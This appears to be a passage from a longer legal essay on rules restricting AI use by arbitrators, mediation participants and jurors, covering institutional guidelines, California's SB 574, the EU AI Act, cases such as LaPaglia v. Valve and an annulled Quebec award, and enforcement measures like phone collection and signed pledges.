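Professional bodies and arbitral institutions have written most of the rules on arbitrators' use of AI. The main texts all let arbitrators use it but not delegate the decision to it. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, updated its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* in September 2025. HFW's *New CIArb Guidelines on the Use of AI in Arbitration* explains that tribunals may use AI to work more efficiently and improve their decisions, but should check its output independently. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a nonprofit in California, has stricter wording. Its sixth guideline forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their personal mandate" to an AI tool, according to Global Arbitration News' *The New Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*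 (2024). The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) issued principles in 2023 and have since replaced them with *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*.

The texts differ more on what an arbitrator should tell the parties:

| Text | When an arbitrator should disclose AI use |
|---|---|
| Ciarb guideline | The text encourages her to consult the parties first |
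| SVAMC guidelines | Case by case, but always before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record |
| AAA-ICDR guidance | When AI materially affects the process or her reasoning |
| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce guide | The text encourages disclosure if AI helps her research, interpret or apply facts and law |
| Vienna International Arbitral Centre note | At her discretion |

One draft of SVAMC's guidelines would have required disclosure whenever AI could materially affect the outcome, but the final version replaced this with a case-by-case assessment, according to *SVAMC Issues Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration*. The AAA-ICDR test, described in Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, leaves the arbitrator to judge whether her own use was material. An arbitrator who thinks AI merely tidied up her reasoning will probably decide she has nothing to disclose. The Stockholm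 and Vienna texts, both covered in Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026), also leave disclosure largely to the arbitrator. Some institutions have no specific guidance on AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (February 2026).

None of these guidelines carries a penalty of its own. Linklaters' *Charting the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) calls the Ciarb guideline a "non-binding soft law instrument". An institution can decline to appoint an arbitrator again, or remove her from a case under its ordinary rules on misconduct, but neither step automatically follows a breach of the guidelines.

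The parties can make the limits binding by writing them into their agreement or asking the tribunal to put them in a procedural order. Ciarb supplies a model agreement and two model orders, according to Blakes' *CIArb Issues Its First Guidelines for the Use of AI in Arbitration*. SVAMC's model clause, which the Canadian law firm Osler reproduces, applies its guidelines only "as guiding principles", and a losing party would find it hard to persuade a court that an arbitrator had broken an agreed procedure by departing from one. The party would have a much better case if the order stated what the arbitrator must not do.

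### Binding law in California and the European Union

California has gone further by putting the duty into a statute. Senate Bill 574 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), and under the state's usual timetable it will take effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reports that arbitrators may not delegate decision-making to AI tools and must take full responsibility for an award whether or not AI helped with it. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) notes that the version introduced in January set no penalties for arbitrators. Even without penalties, a losing party can argue that an arbitrator who broke the statute exceeded her powers.

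The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis from July. The association had a product at stake, an AI Arbitrator that assesses the evidence and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and issue. The tool is currently limited to construction disputes decided on documents alone. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association expects it to shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued that an early version of the bill would have made the tool "virtually unusable" in California.

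Whether using such a tool breaches the duty not to delegate depends on where the duty comes from. If it exists to protect the parties' choice of decision-maker, parties who choose an AI draft with human review get what they agreed to. A statute can override that choice. However, David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which prohibits states from interfering with arbitration's fundamental attributes.

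The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than awards. It classes as high-risk any system intended to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. Anyone who uses a high-risk system professionally must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help a party challenge an award, since the deadline for doing so is only three months in Quebec and under American federal law. The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

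Even when the duties apply, they may not cover the most likely breach, which is an arbitrator asking an ordinary chatbot about her case. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by the purpose its provider intends, so her question may not make the chatbot high-risk. The Act also exempts some systems that do only preparatory work. That exemption probably covers a system that indexes exhibits, but it might not cover one that selects the important evidence for a summary.

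### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

In the first case to test whether an arbitrator's alleged use of AI could undo an award, the court did not decide the question. John LaPaglia claimed that Valve, which runs the online computer game store Steam, had overcharged him by about $3,267 through anticompetitive conduct. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, and rejected it on 7 January 2025. That April, LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He objected to the joint hearing and to the exclusion of an expert report, and alleged that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

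Much of the evidence for this was circumstantial. According to the petition, Saydah had mentioned during a break that he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and had also said that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos Islands. He issued the 29-page award on the day he was due to leave, 15 days after the final brief. That was fast, given the 2,000-page transcript, but possible. He would have had to read about 133 pages and write two pages a day, and he had already sat through the hearing.

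A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written one paragraph of the award, and it replied that the awkward, repetitive phrasing suggested AI had. This is very weak evidence, because ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other users and was not built to detect AI writing.

The statements in the award were better evidence. LaPaglia said that several of its claims about the games market appeared nowhere in the record, including that Roblox, a gaming platform, had done well with horror content. LaPaglia called this false in the petition because Roblox "is a children's game with no horror elements", but Roblox hosts many horror games made by its users. The award also stated that Sony and Microsoft had formed a partnership on cloud gaming "just last year". The two companies announced it in May 2019, more than five years before the award. A language model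 or a person could have copied the phrase from an old article. Either way, if nobody had raised the partnership at the hearing, Saydah had used outside information. LaPaglia could have complained about that without proving where the information came from.

LaPaglia relied on section 10(a)(4) of the Federal Arbitration Act, which lets a court annul an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers". The parties' contract provided for a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and a statement of reasons, and he argued that this meant a human had to make the decision and give the reasons. He compared the case to *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court annulled an award because one panel member was an unqualified impostor.

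Valve replied that LaPaglia's only evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of a single paragraph, which understated his case. Valve also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for filing a brief with fake citations generated by AI. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 decision that does not contain it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025).

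The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A dispute of this kind must involve more than $75,000 to reach a federal court, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, even after tripling. By then, according to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award. The federal court did not decide whether section 10(a)(4) covers delegation to AI. The dismissal shows that consumers with small claims will usually have to take such a complaint to a state court.

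### The award with invented authorities

The Quebec case had much better evidence, because the arbitrator's mistakes were easy to check. A care provider, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about C$1.2 million from a regional health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority replied that Osman had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the dispute. Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had selected from a list of ten arbitrators, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as late in August.

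Jeanniot's legal reasoning rested on a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that without an expert, the judge, Sheehan, could not conclude that Jeanniot had used AI or that the sources were fictitious. Sheehan disagreed because he had to decide only what was more likely than not. Since every source Jeanniot relied on was fictitious, Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown called this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

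That inference may have gone too far. Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If his account is right, he decided the case himself and the tool supplied the citations. He still skipped part of the job, because reading real cases, instead of citing fictitious ones unread, might have changed his mind.

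Sheehan relied on this possibility when he found that the breach "likely had a significant impact on the outcome". But earlier in the judgment, he discussed a real 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a similar notice requirement. A proper search could have found that decision and led Jeanniot to the same result. The judgment is more convincing on the arbitrator's failure to do his own work than on whether that failure changed who won.

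The case also shows that annulment can depend on how a complaint is framed. Sheehan rejected the claimants' argument that the award was wrong in law and contrary to public policy, because a legal error is not a ground for annulment in Quebec. If Jeanniot had cited five real authorities and misunderstood all of them, the award would probably have stood. The judge annulled it on the ground that citing invented authorities breached the procedure the parties had agreed on.

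Sheehan added that minor use of AI, or a false reference on a less important issue, might lead to a different result. He distinguished immigration cases in which Canada's Federal Court had upheld decisions made with the help of Chinook software, because the evidence there showed that an officer had made the decision. An arbitrator who keeps her notes and early drafts could offer similar evidence in her defence.

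### How many arbitrators use AI

No published survey appears to have measured how many arbitrators use AI to research, reason about or draft their awards. Mondaq's *Setting Standards* reports the closest figure, from a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London in which 90% of respondents expected to use AI for research, data analytics and document review. About 2,400 people answered, but they were describing expected use, and many were lawyers for the parties. Those lawyers can use AI to sort their clients' documents without breaching an arbitrator's duties. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer, told Bloomberg that arbitration's confidentiality makes it unclear how widely arbitrators use these tools.

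Judges may be a reasonable comparison for arbitrators, since they do similar work. Most of the federal judges who answered the survey described earlier had used AI in their work. Arbitrators are usually under more pressure to save time, because the parties are paying for it, but many have no staff to set up the tools. This comparison can't show how many arbitrators would obey a rule against using AI.

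### A ban on reasoning with an exception for summaries

Suppose the parties to a dispute over a leaking warehouse roof agree on an order that bars the sole arbitrator from using generative AI to evaluate evidence, decide an issue or draft her reasons, but lets her use it to summarise documents in the record. The record runs to 3,000 pages. The table shows what she might do, roughly in sequence.

| What she asks the program to do | Does the order allow it? | What the parties could notice |
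|---|---|---|
| List the emails by date | Yes | An event missing from the award, if the list left it out |
| Summarise each side's strongest arguments | Doubtful, since choosing the strongest is a form of evaluation | An argument that the award never addresses |
| Say which engineer is more convincing | No | Nothing, if she explains the conclusion in her own words |
| Draft the reasons | No | Possibly facts from outside the record, or an argument that nobody made |
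| Find cases that support her draft | Unclear, since the order does not mention research | Invented citations, if she doesn't check them |

An arbitrator who asks AI which engineer to believe and adopts the answer has handed over the central question in the case. This is the most serious breach in the table and the hardest to detect, because a competent arbitrator can then write three persuasive pages about that engineer's evidence, all of it from the record. The parties would see more signs of trouble if she had only asked AI for citations and forgotten to check them.

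Even permitted AI summaries can shape the decision. BCLP's *AI in International Arbitration* quotes the Ciarb guideline's warning that an arbitrator who uses AI to analyse the facts may end up considering "a limited selection determined by an AI Tool". Suppose a tenant's witness testifies that the roof leaked before the repairs. If the summary omits this, the arbitrator may never look for it. The tenant's lawyers will see that the award overlooks the point, but they would have no way of telling whether the AI left it out or the arbitrator missed it.

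Errors in citations will also become a less useful clue as AI tools improve. If an arbitrator copies ten citations from an AI tool without checking them, and each independently has a 10% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the tool improves until only one citation in 100 is invented, that chance falls to about 10%. The arbitrator has done equally little of her own research in both cases, but in the second there will usually be no invented citation to reveal it.

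The parties could improve the order by defining a summary as an account of a single document, which would leave less room for selection. They could also require the arbitrator to save every AI conversation about the case. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. She could give the record to the institution in a sealed file, opened only if a court asks for it, so that the parties would not see her deliberations. An honest arbitrator who misread the order would then leave evidence of what happened, though one who meant to break it could use another account.

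A three-member tribunal offers a better check on AI use because the members discuss the case and exchange drafts, and one of them may ask where a passage came from. But they are also busy, and may welcome a good draft without asking about its source.

### Whether reasons and reputation make the rules stronger

These rules should arguably work better than the ban for jurors. An arbitrator depends on her reputation for future appointments, while a juror will probably never serve again. The arbitrator is also more likely to understand the rule, since she may have negotiated its wording. She also gives reasons, which the parties can check. If a juror had relied on Jeanniot's invented cases, nobody would have known unless the juror mentioned them.

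An arbitrator's concern for her reputation can deter only breaches she thinks others might discover. Most awards are confidential, so even a bad one may damage her reputation only among the few lawyers who read it. Jeanniot's mistakes became widely known because the losing side went to court. Hundreds of the conference reviewers described earlier broke a ban they had accepted, despite the risk to their careers. Career concerns may also encourage arbitrators to use AI, because parties like to reappoint those who produce clear awards quickly.

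Written reasons therefore help mostly against careless use. They expose an arbitrator who copies a false citation or a stray fact, and this may be enough to make most arbitrators check their work. They do little to reveal one who asks a good model to assess the case and then writes the award herself. The parties are then in much the same position as those in a jury trial, and arguably a worse one if she sits alone, since a juror who consults AI may tell the other 11.

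Critics add that even a party who discovers a breach may have no remedy. American courts can annul an award only on a few grounds, such as bias, misconduct or excess of powers, and generally may not examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubted that an invented citation alone "would be enough" to annul an award. In *VIP Mortgage v. Gates* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an award despite a clear factual error, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error*. English law allows a challenge for serious irregularity, but the losing party must also show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. That is hard to show when the breach is a private conversation with a chatbot. An American defendant can at least argue that the court should presume prejudice if a juror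 consulted AI.

This objection is strong for the United States but overstated as a general claim. The Quebec judge annulled an award even though the law there also forbids courts to review the merits, because he treated delegation as a procedural defect. French law may be even more favourable to such a challenge, since it allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. Mayer Brown suggests that a court there could annul an award that AI had in effect decided. *LaPaglia* does not settle the matter for the United States, because the case failed on the size of the claim. A clear order against using AI to decide the case would also help, since the losing party could then argue that the arbitrator broke the parties' agreement, without asking the court to review her reasoning.

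Even when annulment is available, it burdens the parties. In Quebec the health authority had done nothing wrong, but it lost an award in its favour and had to argue the same point again before a new arbitrator. The parties would do better to prevent the breach or learn of it earlier. They can ask the arbitrator at the start which tools she uses, and require her to declare in the award that she followed the order. Some arbitrators would sign a false declaration, but one who might have stretched the meaning of "summary" in private would have to decide whether to sign. If she signed falsely and her chat history later came to light, the losing party could show that she had misled the parties as well as broken the order.

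## Restrictions on AI during mediation

The comparison with juries is weakest in mediation, because nobody imposes a decision on the parties. A party who gets bad advice from AI can at worst refuse a good offer or accept a poor one, which she was free to do anyway. The other side may lose a settlement it wanted, but it had no right to a settlement.

AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), written by an association of family-court professionals with American lawyers' and mediators' groups, encourages outside advice. Under these standards, mediators should give parties time to consult lawyers, financial experts, therapists, religious figures, elders or friends, even during the mediation. If a party may ask a friend whether to accept an offer, a rule against asking a chatbot needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to asking a friend.

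There are three possible reasons to restrict AI during mediation. Typing an offer into a chatbot sends confidential material to a company. Some AI tools record or transcribe what people say. And a mediator who relies on AI may favour one side, or appear to. The third reason applies only to mediators, because parties and their lawyers are supposed to take sides.

### Mediators

Most of the written guidance is for mediators. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (June 2025) suggest uses of AI for mediators, parties and lawyers, list safeguards, and include a sample statement for disclosing AI use. According to slides by Mc Laughin (2026), the guidelines are voluntary and were the first instrument dedicated to AI in mediation.

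The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026) is stricter about caucuses. Under the guide, mediators must never put confidential material into a public chatbot. They may enter admissions and settlement positions from private sessions only into an audited enterprise tool and with the party's consent. Microsoft, which sells such tools, co-published the guide, but the distinction is sensible. A mediator often knows both sides' limits. If she types both into one conversation and asks for a compromise, the AI's proposal may reveal one of those limits.

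AI can also make a mediator less neutral without her noticing. Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026) points out that if one party's brief is longer and better written, an AI summary may give that party's version too much weight. SMC tells mediators not to ask AI who is more credible or what settlement would be fair. In Britain, the Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) asks mediators to consider whether a tool could make them appear partial.

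The texts differ on whether the parties must agree to the mediator's use of AI. AFCC says mediators should obtain informed consent from all parties before using technology, which it defines to include AI. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology*, dated July 2026, adds that parties who are uncomfortable should be able to opt out of the mediation. SMC's sample statement only informs the parties that the mediator intends to use AI and invites them to raise concerns. Slaw's sample clause is similar. A party who dislikes the idea must then object to the mediator, whose goodwill she needs, so her silence is poor evidence of consent.

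### Lawyers

A lawyer may use AI to test arguments or prepare a client, because advocacy is her job. Her main limits are confidentiality and the rules on recording. Willhite and Levin (2026), in *Navigating the Digital Courtroom*, summarise State Bar of California guidance that lawyers should ask IT or security specialists whether a platform adequately protects confidential information. They noted in March that Senate Bill 574, then still proposed, would codify this guidance. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement*, published this month, warns that giving an unvetted model unredacted records or settlement proposals could waive attorney-client privilege.

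AI notetakers raise a separate problem because some may not give the notice needed to record a meeting legally, according to a National Law Review article. The article lists nine states, including California, Florida and Illinois, where recording requires everyone's consent. Mediation providers' rules often forbid recording anyway. In July 2025, CPR (2025), an American dispute-resolution provider, brought into force a mediation procedure that requires participants to turn off any meeting-platform function that records, transcribes or summarises the session. It also bars them from recording in other ways without everyone's written consent.

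Lawyers who break these rules risk professional discipline as well as a contract claim, so they have more reason to obey than their clients do.

### Parties

Much less of the guidance covers parties who ask a chatbot in caucus whether to accept an offer. The British and Singaporean texts address only mediators' own use. Virginia's guidance comes closest to addressing use by parties. It advises mediators to set ground rules on technology for the parties as well as themselves, and not to ignore the possibility that a party is secretly using AI, but it doesn't say what the rules should be or how a mediator could check.

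Parties are mostly bound by the agreement they sign or the provider's rules they adopt. CPR's procedure does not mention AI, but it forbids parties from disclosing proposed settlement terms to "any person who is not associated with participants in the process", unless everyone agrees or the law requires it. In an agreement used by Judicate West, a California provider, participants promise "not to use artificial intelligence technology or record, by any means," what people say or do before, during or after the session.

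That sentence has two plausible meanings. Read literally, it bans all use of AI, including a lawyer's drafting software. But it follows a passage about telephone and video sessions, and the rest of it concerns recording, so the drafters may have meant only AI notetakers. A party who privately asks a chatbot a question could honestly believe that the sentence doesn't apply to her.

### A confidential offer pasted into a chatbot

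Suppose a dismissed sales manager without a lawyer is in an online mediation with her former employer, who offers $60,000. Alone in her virtual caucus room, she pastes the terms into a free chatbot and asks whether to accept. The chatbot values her claim at $85,000 and advises her to refuse. She rejects the offer, and the mediation ends without a settlement.

Whether she has broken a promise depends on which agreement she signed:

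| What she might do | CPR procedure | Judicate West agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what similar claims are worth, without mentioning the mediation | Allowed | Unclear |
| Paste in the employer's offer | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| Let an app transcribe the session without consent | Breach | Breach |
| Refuse the offer | Allowed | Allowed |

Under CPR's procedure, a party who asks a chatbot about an offer breaches the rule by disclosing the offer, not by taking advice. She could argue that a chatbot is not a "person", but the better answer is that the company running it is a legal person and her message went to its servers. On a strict reading, she would also break the rule by reading the offer to her sister, unless the sister was taking part in the mediation. A mediator who follows AFCC's advice to let parties consult friends should therefore make sure the agreement permits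 it.

Probably nobody would find out that she had consulted a chatbot, because the mediator is in another virtual room and the employer knows only that she refused. She might reveal this by mentioning the chatbot or quoting its reasoning. Otherwise the evidence is in her chatbot account, and the employer would have to ask for it in a later lawsuit.

Such requests are becoming more realistic. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) reports that chatbot records are becoming a form of evidence that parties to civil cases can be made to produce. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had made with the chatbot Claude. That was a criminal case with no mediation, so it does not decide whether a court could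 order the sales manager to produce her chat. An article in San Francisco Attorney Magazine, by someone who helped draft California's mediation confidentiality laws, considers whether AI use endangers that confidentiality after *Heppner* and finds the answer less clear in most other states and in federal court than in California.

### Why a breach is hard to prove and to remedy

"Confidentiality" in mediation can mean several different protections. *Everyday Ethics in Mediation Litigation* (Bogaards, Hanover and colleagues, 2026) separates the rules on what evidence a court may hear, the mediator's duty not to tell one side the other's secrets, and the general promise to keep outsiders from learning what happened. The sales manager broke only that promise, and the rules on evidence may prevent the employer from proving it.

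CPR's procedure makes offers and statements from the mediation inadmissible "for any purpose" in litigation between the parties and protects them from discovery. It also protects the mediator from having to testify unless a court orders it. Evidence already available to a court does not become protected just because someone used it in the mediation. This limit might help the employer obtain a conversation she had with the chatbot a month earlier, but probably not one that quotes the offer.

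California's statute is stricter still. It makes mediation communications inadmissible in non-criminal cases, and courts there do not create exceptions to punish misconduct. As Feffer (2025) recounts, the state's Supreme Court held in *Foxgate* (2001) that any conflict between confidentiality and policing lawyers' conduct was "a matter for legislative, not judicial, action." It did the same ten years later in *Cassel*, where a client suing his own lawyers could not use their private discussions about the mediation as evidence. If those discussions are protected, a party's conversation with a chatbot about an offer may be too. Evidence that the party had breached confidentiality would then be inadmissible under the same confidentiality rule. The rule on jury secrecy, by contrast, has an exception that lets jurors testify about outside information.

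Even if the employer proved the breach, it would have trouble showing a loss. Contract damages compensate for harm that the breach caused. She breached the contract by sending the offer to the company that runs the chatbot, but the employer's loss came from her refusal of the offer, which was not a breach. A court could order her to delete the conversation and not repeat the disclosure, but it could not make her accept the $60,000.

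The contract could set its own remedy, such as making the party who breaks the rule pay the other side's wasted mediation fees. CPR already does something similar by requiring a party who tries to force the mediator to testify to cover the resulting legal costs. The mediator can also withdraw if she believes a party is acting in bad faith, though withdrawing is little use once the talks have failed.

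Courts can be tougher when they have ordered the mediation themselves. In *Hand v. Walnut Valley Sailing Club* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a man's entire lawsuit because he had emailed other club members an account of a confidential mediation. The club found out because he had told so many people. Sharing the same account with a chatbot would be harder to discover, since no other members would receive it.

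### What is known about AI use in mediation

No published survey appears to have measured how many parties consult chatbots during mediation, how many realise that a confidentiality clause may cover this, or how many obey a ban like Judicate West's. There is also no figure for how often breaches are detected. The jury surveys are no substitute, because jurors have sworn to decide on the evidence, while a party to a mediation is looking after her own money.

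There is slightly more information about mediators. In a February presentation (Santa Clara Law, 2026), mediators reported using AI mostly for preparation and less during sessions, and then largely in breaks. Some asked it for a likely settlement range or help with a proposal. Others had tried AI and stopped using it. These accounts don't show how common each practice is. For *AI and Community Mediation*, Stephens (2025) interviewed six experts and called the subject "unexplored terrain".

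Lawyers say that clients' chatbot use makes cases harder to settle. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports complaints about unrealistic expectations, irrelevant case law and clients who second-guess their lawyers. In North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026), a lawyer describes clients who arrive with the outcome already worked out. These complaints are credible but one-sided, because chatbots compete with lawyers' advice and a lawyer is unlikely to notice when a client accepts a sensible offer because a chatbot had lowered her hopes.

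An older experiment suggests how a chatbot could make settlement harder. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs negotiate over the same accident claim. When participants knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. A party who asks a chatbot about her claim has usually read everything knowing which side she is on, and she describes it from that side. But the experiment did not involve AI, and a chatbot can also point out weaknesses she has overlooked.

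### Whether to ban parties' use of chatbots

The best argument against a ban is that it would take help away from people without lawyers. CPR's procedure forbids mediators to give legal advice, and AFCC has mediators refer unrepresented parties to an independent lawyer, which many cannot afford. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* describes chatbots that offer free legal information and AI coaches that help parties prepare for mediation. Without such help, the sales manager would have to judge the offer alone, while her employer could ask its lawyer. A ban would also restrict only the parties who obeyed it, and neither side could tell whether the other had.

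The argument for a ban is that a party may anchor on a wrong figure, meaning that she judges every later offer against it. The Slaw column warns that AI settlement ranges can look more precise than their assumptions justify. Suppose the chatbot reached $85,000 by giving the sales manager a 70% chance of winning $150,000, less $20,000 in legal costs:

0.70 × $150,000 − $20,000 = $85,000

If her real chance of winning is 40%, the claim is worth $40,000 and she should have taken the $60,000 offer. The offer is worth more than a trial whenever her chance is below about 53%. The chatbot's advice therefore depended on its estimate of that chance, which it made without hearing the employer's witnesses or knowing what the employer had told the mediator in caucus.

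AI valuations can also help parties settle. Jacksonville Daily Record's *AI and mediation* argues that data on past verdicts can persuade a party to lower an unrealistic demand. Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a case in which ChatGPT suggested $275,000, the mediators kept the figure from the parties, and they settled at $270,000. This is a single anecdote, and people are more likely to retell a close match than a miss. At most, it shows that ChatGPT predicted what these parties would accept, which may differ from a fair price.

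The risk of a wrong valuation does not justify a ban, since a party may also get one from her sister or an overconfident lawyer, and nobody proposes to forbid those conversations. A narrower rule, against recording the session or giving a chatbot the other side's offers and other disclosures, is justified by the need for confidentiality. It would be about as hard to enforce as a ban, but it is easier to explain and would be only a small burden on an honest party. The sales manager could describe her own job, dismissal and losses to the chatbot, ask what such a claim might be worth, and compare the answer with the $60,000 herself. The rule would keep the employer's offer confidential but would not stop her from anchoring on a bad estimate.

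## Phone removal, answered questions, supervised tools and chatbot warnings

The simplest way to support a ban is to take away the devices jurors would use to break it. A court can collect phones every morning, or only once the jury starts to deliberate, and return them when jurors go home. In England, a 2015 amendment to the Juries Act lets a judge order jurors to surrender their devices if this serves the interests of justice and is proportionate. The order can apply only while jurors are in the court building, or on a visit or overnight stay that the court has arranged. It can't cover an ordinary evening at home, when Juror 5 in *Hicks* ran his known searches for the co-defendant.

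Suppose a trial runs from a Monday to the Friday of the following week. A juror who is awake for 16 hours a day has 192 waking hours in those 12 days and spends about 80 of them at court. If the court takes her phone every day she attends, she is without it for about 42% of the time in which she could consult a chatbot. If the court takes it only for one day of deliberations, she is without it for about 4% of that time.

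In *The Gen Z Juror*, a 2020 law review article, Tenzer reports that phone bans in American courtrooms have met little resistance. In one of her examples, a federal court upheld a Michigan county's ban on electronic devices in its courts and accepted that preventing juror research was a legitimate purpose. She gives no figures on whether any ban reduced juror research, and notes that jurors can still search when court is not in session.

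Collecting phones can at least prevent some disputes that are hard to resolve later. In the Clancy case, it would have avoided the argument over whether a juror scrolled on his phone during deliberations.

Tenzer's main worry is that jurors without phones will be too anxious to concentrate. She relies on an article by Patrick Brayer, who traces people's emotional dependence on phones partly to disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, when survivors had no other way to reach their families. A day at court is very different. A juror with a sick child does need to be reachable, but the court can mostly solve this by giving her family a number that its staff will answer. The bigger weakness of taking phones away is that a juror may hand over her phone and keep a watch, a tablet or a pair of smart glasses that can also reach a chatbot.

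### Housing jurors under supervision

Sequestration means housing jurors together under supervision, either for the whole trial or while they deliberate. It covers the evenings that phone collection misses. English juries used to stay together overnight, usually in a hotel, once they had started deliberating. In 1994, Parliament allowed judges to send them home. Under the old practice, court officers would have supervised Juror 5 on the evening of 19 March.

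Sequestration is expensive, though perhaps less so than one might expect. In 2013, the sheriff's office in Seminole County, Florida, spent about $33,000 housing the jury in George Zimmerman's murder trial for 22 nights, or $1,500 a night. At that rate, ten nights would cost $15,000. Thomas's figures suggest that about half of all juries include somebody who looks up a legal term, if jurors act independently. If sequestration prevented all of these lookups, a court would spend about $30,000 for each jury in which it prevented one. James Smith's breach in Liverpool cost the courts and prosecutors far more. But few lookups lead to a retrial, and many probably make no difference to the verdict.

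The sum also leaves out the burden on jurors. Parents of young children and people who care for relatives would ask the judge to excuse them, so the jury would be less representative. Jurors who are eager to go home may also put more pressure on the last holdout.

Even sequestration depends on how closely officers watch the jurors. During an English double murder trial in 1994, several jurors staying at a hotel made a Ouija board and asked one of the victims who had killed him. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. If officers failed to find a juror's phone, the juror could consult a language model stored on it without an internet connection. Courts can reasonably reserve sequestration for the few trials with overwhelming publicity, where jurors may encounter outside information without looking for it.

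### Written guidance and signed promises

A leaflet costs almost nothing, and jurors can take it home. English jurors understood the ban much better after the courts introduced their written notice. Courts could also use a notice about AI to settle the doubtful cases that a short spoken warning leaves open. They could tell jurors not to upload exhibits or trial notes, to scroll past AI summaries on anything connected with the case, and to treat an offline program like any other. They could add that jurors may use a calculator on figures already in evidence. The experiments described earlier give modest support for including reasons, and a page has room for them.

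Giving jurors the law in writing might help even more, since they most often admit to looking up legal terms. In part of her 2010 study, Thomas had jurors watch a simulated trial and tested whether they understood the judge's directions. Only 31% fully understood them in the terms the judge had used. Among jurors who also received a written summary, 48% did. A juror with a definition of recklessness in front of her has less need to ask a chatbot for one. However, more than half of the jurors with the summary still did not fully understand the directions, and the study did not test whether written directions reduce jurors' own research.

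Judges can also ask jurors to sign a promise. In 2011, Judge Shira Scheindlin had the jurors in the New York trial of the arms dealer Viktor Bout sign a pledge not to research the case online. The best-known evidence that signatures make people honest was a 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues, which reported that people were more truthful when they signed a form before filling it in. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong signs that somebody had fabricated data.

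*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with more encouraging results. It tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played a game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect, so a court can't assume that every oath will work.

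Jurors have already sworn an oath, so a pledge would probably affect their behaviour less than it affected players who had made no earlier promise. But the pledge is more specific. A juror can believe that asking a chatbot a quick question will help her keep the traditional oath to give a true verdict, but not that it is consistent with "I will not ask an AI program about this case." A signature would also make it easier to prove that she broke the rule knowingly.

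The court could ask jurors to sign again each morning to confirm that they followed the rule the night before. A juror who had broken it would then have to admit it or lie every morning. Some would lie, just as some of the conference reviewers broke a policy they had accepted. But a juror who had read an AI summary without thinking would have an easy chance to mention it.

### Letting jurors ask the court instead

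A juror who consults a chatbot because she is confused needs an answer as much as a warning. In many American courts, judges let jurors submit written questions for witnesses. The judge shows each question to the lawyers, hears any objections, and decides whether to put it to the witness. Jurors can also send the judge questions about the law. In both cases the answer becomes part of the record, and the parties can respond to it, which they could not do with a chatbot's answer.

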